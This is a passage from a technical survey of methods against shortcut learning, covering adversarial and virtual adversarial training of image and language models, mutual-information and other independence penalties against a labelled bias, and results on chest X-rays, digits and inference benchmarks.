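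Finding the worst perturbation takes some care. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow. Close to zero, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst r of length ε therefore points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Computing H for an image with thousands of pixels would be far too expensive, so Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which never writes H down:

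1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the input by ξd, where ξ is tiny (they use one millionth), and compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the perturbation at that point. This gradient is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary.
4. Set the perturbation to r = εd.

Multiplying by H stretches d most along the dominant eigenvector, so d turns towards it. Suppose an input has two numbers and H has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A random start of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (5.4, 0.8), which rescales to (0.99, 0.15). This one iteration raises the divergence from 43% to 98% of the largest possible value. One iteration was also enough in the experiments, so VAT needs at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

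VAT worked well on the problems it was designed for. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate with 60,000 labels was 1.11% after ordinary training, 0.71% with adversarial perturbations based on the labels and 0.64% with VAT. When Miyato and colleagues used only 100 of the labels and left the other images unlabelled, the error rate was 1.36% with VAT and 6.81% with perturbations in random directions. These results come from test images similar to the training images, so they provide little evidence about shortcuts.

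Using unlabelled data may even spread a shortcut. In a toy demonstration with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, VAT pushed the decision boundary away from the data until all the points in a cluster had the same label. This helps if the clusters correspond to the classes. But if chest X-rays cluster more clearly by hospital than by disease, VAT would give all of a hospital's images the same diagnosis.

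### Perturbing word vectors

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so some methods replace whole words, for example with substitutes proposed by a language model. But a replacement can change the correct label, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *FreeLB* that only human checks can rule this out. They instead perturb the embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts words or pieces of words before processing them.

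FreeLB starts from a random perturbation and improves it over K gradient steps. Each backward pass yields the gradient for the perturbation and, with almost no extra computation, the gradient for the model's parameters. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients over the K steps and then updates the model once, so the model learns from every perturbation, not only the last. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues cite drops in accuracy on clean images of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet for adversarially trained image classifiers.

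*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applies a penalty like VAT's to embeddings while adapting a pretrained model to a task. It adds the divergences in both directions, so the penalty for the change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) is 0.33 + 0.45 = 0.78 bits. With SMART, BERT-base improved from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. SMART also limits how far the model's predictions may change from one update to the next, so these gains don't come from the perturbations alone.

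Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduce ALUM in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. ALUM moves VAT to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to fill in masked words. They found that the virtual version worked better here than the label-based one, particularly where labels are noisy. For example, if the masked word in "The banker saw the ___" is "actor", then "judge" would also make a good sentence, but label-based training would still train the model to predict "actor" under attack. They give the penalty a weight of 10 in pretraining and 1 when adapting the model to a task.

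Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that swaps words, because it can reach vectors that belong to no word. But it can replace one word with another only if the radius is large enough to reach the other word's vector. SMART and ALUM let each number in an embedding move by only 0.00001, which is far too little to turn "doctors" into "lawyer". The vectors for "lawyer" in the premise and the hypothesis also remain almost identical, so a model can still detect that the sentences share the word.

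### Feature size against the radius

A linear classifier with two features, one core and one shortcut, shows which cues this kind of training keeps. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is always 0.5y. The shortcut is 2y in 95% of the training examples and −2y in the rest. The classifier predicts the sign of the features' weighted sum, with weight w₁ on the core feature and w₂ on the shortcut. The adversary may change each feature by up to 0.6 (the ℓ∞ radius).

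Without an adversary, using the core feature alone gets every example right. With one, the adversary can move a core feature of 0.5 to −0.1 and overturn the prediction every time. It can only move a shortcut of 2 to 1.4, which keeps its sign. If both weights are positive, the worst-case score in favour of the correct label is

0.5w₁ + 2w₂ − 0.6(w₁ + w₂) = −0.1w₁ + 1.4w₂

on a bias-aligned example, and −0.1w₁ − 2.6w₂ on a bias-conflicting one. Any weight on the core feature lowers the score on both kinds of example. The best linear classifier under attack therefore ignores the core feature, accepts errors on 5% of the training data, and falls to chance when the shortcut stops predicting the label.

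Now let the shortcut have size 0.1, the core feature size 1 and the adversary a radius of 0.2. The worst-case scores become 0.8w₁ − 0.1w₂ and 0.8w₁ − 0.3w₂, so this time it is the weight on the shortcut that only does harm. The table gives the accuracy of each single-feature classifier in the two cases:

| Sizes and radius | Feature used | Training data | Training data under attack | Shortcut unrelated to label |
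|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 0.5, shortcut 2, radius 0.6 | Core | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Core 0.5, shortcut 2, radius 0.6 | Shortcut | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| Core 1, shortcut 0.1, radius 0.2 | Core | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Core 1, shortcut 0.1, radius 0.2 | Shortcut | 95 | 0 | 50 |

In the second case, ordinary training would probably rely mostly on the core feature even without an adversary. Adversarial training has a clearer benefit when the faint shortcut is spread over many inputs. Thirty pixels that each carry a shortcut of size 0.1 add up to 3, more than the core feature's 1, so a model trained in the ordinary way could easily come to depend on them. An adversary that can move each pixel by 0.2 can reverse all thirty, so adversarial training discourages the model from relying on them. A faint pattern left by a scanner might be a shortcut of this kind.

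VAT also favours large features, although it doesn't use the label. Compare two equally confident models, each giving a typical example a score of 1, where the score is the log-odds of the prediction. In the first case above, a model that uses the core feature needs a weight of 2, and a perturbation of 0.6 can lower its score to −0.2. A model that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.5, and the same size of perturbation lowers its score only to 0.7. The VAT penalty is 0.23 bits for the model that uses the core feature and 0.013 bits for the one that uses the shortcut.

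In both methods, the outcome depends on how large a feature is relative to the perturbation radius. Chest X-rays are an unfavourable case because the metal token is bright and sharp, while early signs of disease can be subtle. Word overlap is also a large feature if the adversary can only make tiny changes to word vectors.

### A shared budget makes the shortcut more attractive

Moayeri and colleagues generalise the analysis to linear regression with any number of core features and shortcuts. They show that the adversarial loss of a model with weights θ equals

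c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖*)²,

where σ² is the model's ordinary squared error, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. With ε = 0, this is just σ². Otherwise, the adversary acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, and the attack norm determines how to measure that size (‖θ‖*). For an ℓ2 attack it is the square root of the summed squares, for an ℓ1 attack the largest weight, and for an ℓ∞ attack the sum of the absolute weights.

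Suppose a model can either put a weight of 1 on a core feature or split it into 0.5 on the core feature and 0.5 on an equally large shortcut. Splitting reduces the measured size of the weights from 1 to 0.71 for an ℓ2 attack and to 0.5 for an ℓ1 attack, but leaves it at 1 for an ℓ∞ attack. An adversary with one budget for the whole input has to divide it when the model uses more features, so the shortcut is useful even if it is no larger than the core feature. An ℓ∞ adversary can fully perturb every feature, so the shortcut helps only if it is larger than the core feature, as in the first case of the two-feature example.

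Moayeri and colleagues ran simulations with two core features and three shortcuts. With a larger ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbation budget, models put more weight on the shortcuts. A larger ℓ∞ budget had this effect only after the researchers scaled the shortcuts up. When they then broke the correlation between the shortcuts and the label, performance fell more for models that could use all five features than for models restricted to the two core ones.

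Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes core features and shortcuts occupy separate parts of the input, which fits a background but not the colour of an object. They also acknowledge that it describes the best possible weights rather than the weights that training finds from a limited number of examples.

### Backgrounds in photographs

To test the prediction on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with the same networks after ordinary training. The 20 classifiers were ResNet18 and ResNet50 models, trained with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm at one of five radii per norm.

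One test used ImageNet-9, whose images show objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when the new background comes from a random class instead of from another image of the same class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger gap than the ordinary networks. The ResNet50 with the largest ℓ2 radius lost 18.9% of its accuracy on matching backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

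They also used Waterbirds, where landbirds appear over land and waterbirds over water in 95% of the training images. They froze the networks and trained only a new last layer. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger gap between the usual and unusual backgrounds than the ordinary networks. Because the adversarial training took place on ImageNet, this experiment shows which features such networks provide to a later classifier, not what adversarial training on Waterbirds would do.

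Adversarial training also made the networks less accurate in general, which complicates the comparison. ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 75.8% after ordinary training and 56.1% after adversarial training with the largest ℓ2 radius. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each model's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur to the whole picture but keeps the background, this ratio was about the same for every model. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained models. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so it doesn't test backgrounds alone, but together with ImageNet-9 it makes general weakness an unlikely explanation.

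The evidence for ℓ∞ training is much less consistent. Another test added noise either to the part of an image that defines its class or to the rest of the image. Models trained with ℓ2 attacks became relatively less sensitive to noise in the defining part on both datasets, but models trained with ℓ∞ attacks did so on only one. On a wider version of ResNet50, ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds, which the theory doesn't explain.

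Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a shortcut can protect a model from attack. They tinted small photographs red or green according to their class and trained a ResNet18 on them in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the network withstood attacks on test images that had the same tint. The tint helped up to four times as much on attacked images as on unattacked ones. A model's score under attack can therefore improve because the model relies more on a shortcut, so this score cannot replace a test in which the shortcut fails.

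### Gains on language tests

The language results look better. Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base for a million steps, the last half of them with ALUM. Since the perturbations take time, they also trained a control for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as long. The scores below are F1 for the two question-answering tests and accuracy for the others:

| Test | BERT | BERT, longer pretraining | BERT with ALUM |
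|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

Adversarial SQuAD is the closest of these to a test of a named shortcut, because its distractor sentences share words with the question. ALUM scored 4.2 points higher than the control on Adversarial SQuAD and 1.2 points higher on ordinary SQuAD, so the gap between the two scores shrank from 33.4 points to 30.4. The gain on Adversarial SQuAD is larger than that of Sanh and colleagues' weak-learner product on the same kind of test, but their method changes only the later training on SQuAD, whereas ALUM changes the pretraining. ALUM also improved both SQuAD scores, which most of the debiasing losses fail to do.

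ANLI consists of inference pairs that people wrote to fool strong models, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a description. The most cited ANLI result is for RoBERTa-large, which scored 57.0% with ALUM and 49.7% without it. Liu and colleagues took the 49.7% from the paper that introduced ANLI, and the scores in that paper seem low. BERT-large scored 44.2% there, while the smaller BERT-base scored 47.4% in Liu and colleagues' own experiments. The controlled gain of 2.3 points for BERT-base is a safer estimate of ALUM's effect.

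### Few direct tests on a named bias

A better score on ANLI doesn't show which shortcut, if any, a model has stopped using. ANLI consists of pairs that fooled particular models, and a model can improve on them by learning more about language while relying on word overlap as much as before. Utama and colleagues used the direct tests for inference, which are HANS for word overlap and the hard subset of MNLI for words in the hypothesis that give away the label. Zhu and colleagues evaluated FreeLB on GLUE and two sets of reasoning questions. Jiang and colleagues used GLUE, ANLI and two other inference datasets. To test robustness, Liu and colleagues used the three tests in the table. Published results for VAT on HANS are at best rare, so its effect on the misleading half of that test is still an open question.

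The image results don't settle the question either. Moayeri and colleagues studied networks that had lost up to about 40% of their ordinary accuracy, whereas the language methods use tiny perturbation radii and usually improve ordinary accuracy. Such small perturbations may leave the model's choice of features largely unchanged. The gains may instead come from less overfitting, the benefit Jiang and colleagues intended.

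*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) comes closer to a direct test but doesn't isolate FreeLB's effect. It describes an entry in a competition on separating the logical form of an argument from its content. The team added FreeLB to a multilingual DeBERTa model that they had already trained with several debiasing losses. The combination scored 57.53 on the competition's ranking measure, the same as a version that replaced FreeLB and a squared-error term with a KL penalty. The team credits FreeLB with stabilising the debiased model, but the KL version gave the same benefit without the repeated forward passes. They dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

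## Penalising what a representation reveals about a labelled bias

Perturbation methods need no description of the shortcut. If the training data include a label for it, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, a method can target it directly. Adversarial removal does this with a second classifier that competes with the encoder. The alternative is to add a loss term that measures how strongly the representation depends on the bias.

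### Mutual information in the loss

Mutual information compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

I(u; v) = E[ log₂( p(u, v) / (p(u) · p(v)) ) ].

It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Suppose that half the patients in a set of chest X-rays are men and half are sick, and that sex matches the diagnosis (sick men, healthy women) in 95% of the images. Sick men and healthy women then each make up 47.5% of the images, compared with 25% if sex and diagnosis were unrelated. Healthy men and sick women each make up 2.5%. So

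I = 0.95 × log₂(0.475/0.25) + 0.05 × log₂(0.025/0.25) ≈ 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits.

With a task classifier c, an encoder f and a labelled bias b, the penalised loss is

L(c(f(x)), y) + λ · I(f(x); b).

Nobody knows the probability distribution of a network's representations, so training has to estimate the second term from samples. An adversary already provides one estimate, because the mutual information is at least the entropy of the bias minus the loss of any classifier that predicts it. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) lists this bound. Gradient reversal therefore pushes down a lower bound on mutual information.

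### Bounds from a trained network

The estimator from *MINE* (2018), mutual information neural estimation, is also a lower bound. It trains a network T, the critic, to score pairs of values. Some pairs come from the same image, while others combine values from two different images. For any critic,

I(u; v) ≥ E_same[ T(u, v) ] − log₂ E_mixed[ 2^T(u, v) ].

The best critic's score is the logarithm of the ratio p(u, v)/(p(u) · p(v)). Suppose the representation is a single binary number that agrees with the patient's sex 95% of the time. The best critic scores agreeing pairs 0.93 and disagreeing pairs −3.32, and the bound equals the true mutual information of 0.71 bits.

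Any worse critic gives a lower value. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) treats this as an advantage, because with large samples the estimate is unlikely to exceed the truth. This is useful for showing that two variables share at least a certain amount of information, but a penalty requires evidence that they share no more than the estimate.

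Suppose the encoder flips its binary number, so that it disagrees with the patient's sex 95% of the time. The number still reveals 0.71 bits about sex. But the critic, not yet updated, scores most same-image pairs −3.32, and the bound falls to −3.1 bits. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) expresses the gap between the bound and the true mutual information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of pairs and the one the critic implies. The encoder can lower the penalty by widening this gap without removing any information, much as it could evade an adversary. Updating the critic more often than the encoder keeps the gap small but takes time. The estimate also depends heavily on the critic's size, the batch size and the learning rate, according to *CCMI* (2019).

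Cheng and colleagues argue that a lower bound is the wrong tool for minimisation and propose an upper bound, CLUB:

I_CLUB = E_same[ log₂ p(b | z) ] − E_mixed[ log₂ p(b | z) ],

where z is the representation. They prove that this is never below the mutual information and equals it only when z and b are independent. In the example it comes to 1.9 bits, well above the true 0.71, but it does fall to zero once the dependence is gone.

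But the proof requires the true probabilities p(b | z), which a network has to learn in practice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that with learned probabilities, the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. It is still one if the network describes the same-image pairs better than the mixed ones. A network that is out of date after the encoder's flip does not meet this condition, and the estimate becomes −1.9 bits. Both estimators therefore need a helper network that stays up to date with the encoder.

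### How much information a sample can confirm

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every estimator. Take any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is right with 99% probability whatever the distribution. With at least 50 samples, its result will almost always be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. To confirm 100 bits, such a method would need more than 90 trillion samples.

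The difficulty comes from the second term of MINE's formula, which averages an exponential. A few very rare pairs can dominate that average. A sample of N pairs has at least a one in four chance of missing an event with probability 1/N, so a cautious estimate has to allow for pairs the sample may have missed. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

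The limit hardly matters for a binary bias such as sex, which carries at most 1 bit, because the formula allows about 18 bits with just 50 samples. It matters when a penalty measures the dependence between two large vectors, which can share hundreds of bits. An estimate far below the true value could then make strongly dependent vectors look nearly independent.

### Measures without a critic

Distance correlation avoids the helper network. For each batch it computes the distances between all pairs of examples, once for each variable, and subtracts the row and column averages (adding back the overall average). If A and B are the resulting tables for N examples, then

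dCov(u, v) = √( Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / N² ),

dCor(u, v) = dCov(u, v) / √( dCov(u, u) · dCov(v, v) ).

The result lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only when the variables are independent. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and v = u², the ordinary correlation is 0 but the distance correlation is 0.56. In the X-ray example, the distance correlation between sex and diagnosis is 0.9.

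The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses similarities instead of distances. A kernel function gives two similar values a score near 1 and two distant values a score near 0. HSIC measures whether examples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. With the usual Gaussian kernel, it too is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, use HSIC when the bias has no label. Texture is their main example. Listing every texture in a set of photographs is impractical, but a network that sees only small patches can use little else. Their method, ReBias, trains the main model f against such restricted models g:

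min over f of { L(f) + λ · max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g · L(g) ] }.

*RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproducibility study, lists the training steps. On each batch, f is first updated to reduce its own loss and its dependence on g. Then g is updated to reduce its own loss and increase its dependence on f, so that g continues to track whatever texture information f still uses. On toy data in which the bias predicted every training label, accuracy on unbiased test data rose from 55% to 89%. The restricted models in that experiment received only the biased input, and this restriction supplied outside information that the training labels lacked.

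Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen family. To penalise a binary bias such as sex, one can compute the MMD between the representations of men and women, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the only function in the family were the predicted diagnosis, a perfect classifier in the example would have an MMD of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

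### An accurate representation has to reveal the bias

A perfect classifier thus incurs a large penalty even if it never uses the patient's sex. If the representation determines the diagnosis, it also reveals whatever the diagnosis reveals about sex, which is 0.71 bits in this training set. No choice of estimator can remove this penalty, because it comes from the association between diagnosis and sex in the data.

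Removing the dependence completely would limit accuracy on the training data to 55%. A prediction that is independent of sex has to call the same proportion of men and women sick, although 95% of the men and 5% of the women are.

Getting even that far would require the model to use sex. One such model correctly diagnoses every healthy man and sick woman, but only 53% of the sick men and healthy women. It has to treat men and women with the same signs of disease differently to even out the totals. A strong enough unconditional penalty can therefore create a bias in the opposite direction.

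One way out is to penalise dependence only among examples with the same label, I(f(x); b | y). Another is to reweight the examples so that bias and label become unrelated, and then penalise the dependence that remains. The weight for an example with label y and bias b is

w(y, b) = p(y) · p(b) / p(y, b).

In the X-ray example, bias-aligned images get 0.25/0.475 = 0.53 and bias-conflicting images get 0.25/0.025 = 10. Each kind then makes up half of the total. The following table gives the information, in bits, that two models' predictions share with the patient's sex:

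| Model | Training data | Within each label | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, uses only signs of disease | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the patient's sex | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |

With either remedy, the penalty can reach zero without any loss of accuracy. Reweighting separates the two models more clearly, but it relies on very few images. With these weights, an average over 100 images is about as stable as an average over 19 equally weighted ones.

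### Which remedy fits which data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right kind of independence depends on how the data arose. They start from a stricter goal, that a prediction should stay the same when only the bias in the input changes. Because inputs altered in this way are rarely available, the researchers derive what the goal implies for ordinary data.

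If the label causes the input, a model that meets the goal is independent of the bias given the label. The label causes the input in X-rays, where disease changes the image, and in MNLI, an inference dataset whose crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit an assigned label.

The answer changes if the input causes the label, as when readers decide from a product review's text whether to mark it as helpful. Suppose the model should ignore whether a review is positive, and book buyers write more positive reviews and give more helpful votes. This common cause links sentiment, the bias, to the label. The predictions of a model that meets the goal are then independent of sentiment without conditioning on the label. Conditioning would do harm, because it can link writing quality to sentiment even if the two were unrelated before. Among reviews with many helpful votes, the badly written ones are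 more likely to be book reviews, and so more likely to be positive.

If the link comes instead from how examples were selected for the dataset, conditioning on the label is right again, provided the association is purely spurious. Anyone using these penalties has to know which case applies, and the training data alone may not be enough to tell.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, using MMD. In one experiment, they replaced "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews with marked versions that correlated with the review's score. Switching the markers changed 1.4% of predictions with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best unconditional one. The unconditional penalty also reduced accuracy much more. In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product belonged to the clothing category, and the unconditional penalty made it more sensitive to swapping positive and negative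 adjectives.

On MNLI, the bias was a negation word in the hypothesis, which often appears in pairs labelled contradiction. The conditional penalty clearly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The unconditional penalty did no better than ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same answer, which satisfies any independence condition.

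A model can meet these conditions and still use the bias. Suppose a model gives one diagnosis to men and another to women in one group of patients, and does the reverse in a second, equally common group. As many men as women may then get each diagnosis, even though sex affects every prediction. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Fawkes and Evans (2023) go further in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showing that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a model comes to ignoring the bias.

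### Reweighting together with a penalty

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) compute an MMD penalty on reweighted data. The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data they make training noisy. The penalty reduces this noise by ruling out models that separate the two groups. In an experiment with photographs of birds, the penalty helped even when background and bird type were unrelated in the training data.

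Their medical test used chest X-rays in which sex predicted pneumonia correctly 90% of the time. The scores are AUROC, for which guessing gives 50:

| Training | Test with the training correlation | Test without the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71 | 62 |
| Reweighting | 86 | 69 |
| Unconditional penalty, no weights | 75 | 70 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 73 | 71 |
| Unconditional penalty with weights | 85 | 75 |

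The unweighted penalty narrows the gap between the two tests mostly by keeping both scores low. Adding the weights raises the scores by 10 and 5 points. Ordinary training's score of 71 is oddly low for a test on which the shortcut works, and its standard error over five runs is 6 points, so some runs may have gone badly.

The conditional penalty suits these data in theory but did worse than the weighted one. Makar and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to estimate from small batches. In a batch of 50 images with 95% agreement, only two or three conflict with the bias, which leaves about one for each label. They also found that an MMD penalty can overfit, so that it is small on the training data but larger on new data. When choosing settings, they therefore discard any model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero.

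Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, describe a case in which rebalancing fails even with unlimited data. Suppose a patch of an X-ray is brighter in sick patients, and one of two scanners brightens it by twice as much as the disease does. If scanner and disease are unrelated, a bright patch still suggests disease, so a model trained on balanced data will use it. But at a hospital that sends most sick patients to the darker scanner, a bright patch suggests that the patient is healthy.

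Their method, NuRD, rebalances the data and then requires the label and the representation together to be independent of the bias. The model can still use a combination of features in which the scanner's effect cancels out. NuRD can also handle a bias that is hard to label. For X-rays, Puli and colleagues computed the penalty using the border of each image, which shows traces of the scanner but not the lungs.

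One experiment with NuRD mixed images from two sources so that the source predicted pneumonia 90% of the time in training, then reversed that relationship in the test data. Accuracy was 37% after ordinary training and 61% with NuRD, where guessing gives 50%. In a second experiment, on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, accuracy rose from 66% with ordinary training to 83% with NuRD, while training on unbiased photographs gave 90%. Both experiments used the image border as the bias. Neither tested reweighting alone, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

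### Three image datasets with a reversed shortcut

Müller and Berens ran the most direct comparison of these measures, using three datasets. In the X-rays described earlier, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In images of handwritten digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was stroke thickness. In retinal scans, the task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial image filter. The shortcut indicated the correct label for 95% of the training images in each dataset.

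Their encoder outputs only four numbers. Two of them feed a linear classifier for the task and the other two feed one for the bias, while the penalty measures the dependence between the two pairs. The adversary instead works on a single shared representation. Rebalancing means drawing the rare combinations more often. Müller and Berens report these AUROC scores on test data in which they had reversed the correlation:

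| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversary | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversary, rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| MINE, rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| MMD, rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 |

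The conflict between accuracy and independence is clearest with the distance-correlation penalty. On the X-rays, the penalty raised the score by 3 points alone and by 39 when combined with rebalancing. But rebalancing alone scored only 1 point less than the combination, and the scores varied by about 4 points between runs. The penalty's benefit is easier to see on the retinal scans, where the combination scored 98 in every run, while rebalancing alone scored 90 and varied by 9 points.

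The adversary did much worse than MINE on the X-rays, and rebalancing closed only part of the gap. The adversary also scored lower on X-rays without the correlation, 83 against MINE's 88, so its weakness isn't limited to the reversed test.

None of the test sets had the same 95% correlation as the training data, so the experiments don't measure how much a penalty would reduce accuracy on such data.

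### What remains in the representation

Müller and Berens also tested whether the two numbers meant for the task still revealed the bias. For each test image, they predicted the bias from the 30 images with the most similar numbers. They used balanced test data, so a representation without the bias would give 50%. The table also shows how long each method took to train on the X-rays:

| Training | Stroke width, % correct | Patient's sex, % correct | Image filter, % correct | Minutes, X-rays |
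|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 85 | 84 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 80 | 2 |
| Adversary | 59 | 69 | 76 | 19 |
| Adversary, rebalancing | 55 | 61 | 65 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalancing | 52 | 54 | 55 | 3 |
| MINE | 48 | 52 | 53 | 52 |
| MINE, rebalancing | 52 | 50 | 54 | 23 |
| MMD | 72 | 82 | 88 | 5 |
| MMD, rebalancing | 98 | 60 | 96 | 1 |

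Rebalancing gave high scores on the reversed test while leaving much of the bias in the representation. The extreme case was MMD with rebalancing on the digits, which scored 97 on the reversed test even though stroke width was almost fully readable from the representation. The leftover information could matter if someone trains a new classifier on the same representation with new biased data, since that could bring the shortcut back.

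MMD may have performed poorly because Müller and Berens's formula compares the distribution of the task numbers with that of the bias numbers, and two variables can have the same distribution while being completely dependent. If both pairs of numbers recorded the patient's sex in the same way, this MMD would be zero. Veitch and colleagues and Makar and colleagues instead compare the representation between groups with different values of the bias, which does test for independence. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against MMD used in that way. Müller and Berens suggest a different explanation for them, which is that kernel-based measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed.

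MINE took by far the longest to train because its critic needs extra updates after each encoder step. On the digits, it took more than eight hours, while distance correlation with rebalancing took three minutes. The two gave nearly the same results on all three datasets, so the faster method is more practical if bias labels are available for rebalancing.

How much each method helped depended on the strength of the correlation in training. On the digits, no method gained much when the shortcut was right for 85% of the images or fewer. At 98%, the best gained 25 to 30 points on the reversed test. On the retinal scans, improvements began at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. For sex and diagnosis, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. Above 90%, the adversary became less effective on the X-rays unless Müller and Berens also rebalanced the data. This fits the arithmetic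 above, since the information shared by label and bias rises from 0.39 bits at 85% agreement to 0.86 bits at 98%.

A two-number representation is very small, and a single known shortcut is easy to target. But the 95% correlation is plausible. Müller and Berens point to a widely used set of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all positive cases came from one source.

### Why MINE worked without rebalancing

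The 0.71-bit bound applies to the training data, whereas Müller and Berens measured leakage on balanced data. This partly explains how MINE, despite the bound and without any rebalancing, produced two numbers that barely reveal the patient's sex and still detect the disease well. If they recorded only the fluid around the lungs, they would reveal 0.71 bits about sex in the training data and none in the balanced test data. A leakage score of 52% is therefore possible even if the numbers are not fully independent of sex in the training data.

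The penalty also doesn't have to reach zero to favour the core feature. If it measures mutual information exactly and the bias numbers record sex perfectly, a model that uses only the signs of disease has a total loss of 0.71λ bits. A model that uses only sex has a loss of 0.29 + λ, and one that ignores the image has a loss of 1. The model that uses only the signs of disease therefore has the lowest loss for any λ below 1.4.

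A similar calculation favours the core feature under distance correlation too, so it can't explain why MINE scored 85 on the reversed X-rays and distance correlation only 49. Müller and Berens give no reason for the difference, so what follows is conjecture. Distance correlation may distinguish the two models too weakly. It is 1 for the model that uses sex and 0.9 for the one that uses signs of disease, so switching from sex to signs of disease cuts the penalty by only 10%, compared with 29% under mutual information. After rebalancing, the switch removes the whole penalty under both measures, which would explain why distance correlation then caught up.

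The difference could also come from the training procedure. On the X-rays, MINE ran for 132 epochs (passes through the data) and distance correlation for 19. The extra updates to MINE's critic may also have stopped the encoder from learning a dependence that the critic couldn't detect. Running distance correlation for 132 epochs would test whether training length explains the difference. Measuring the remaining dependence on new images that have the same correlation as the training data would show how close MINE comes to the bound.

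## Compression and other penalties that do not name the bias

Penalising the information a representation contains about a patient's sex requires sex labels. Without those labels, training can still penalise the information the representation contains about the input as a whole. Other penalties limit the size of the model's scores or weights. These methods need no description of the shortcut, so each relies on an assumption about how shortcuts differ from core features.

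### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, an idea from 1999, is a representation z that predicts the label y while keeping as little as possible about the input x. Training minimises

β · I(x; z) − I(z; y),

where I is mutual information and β sets the price of each bit that z keeps. Nobody can compute these two quantities exactly for a large network, so the variational form replaces them with terms that a network can train on:

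E[ −log q(y | z) ] + β · E[ KL( p(z | x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

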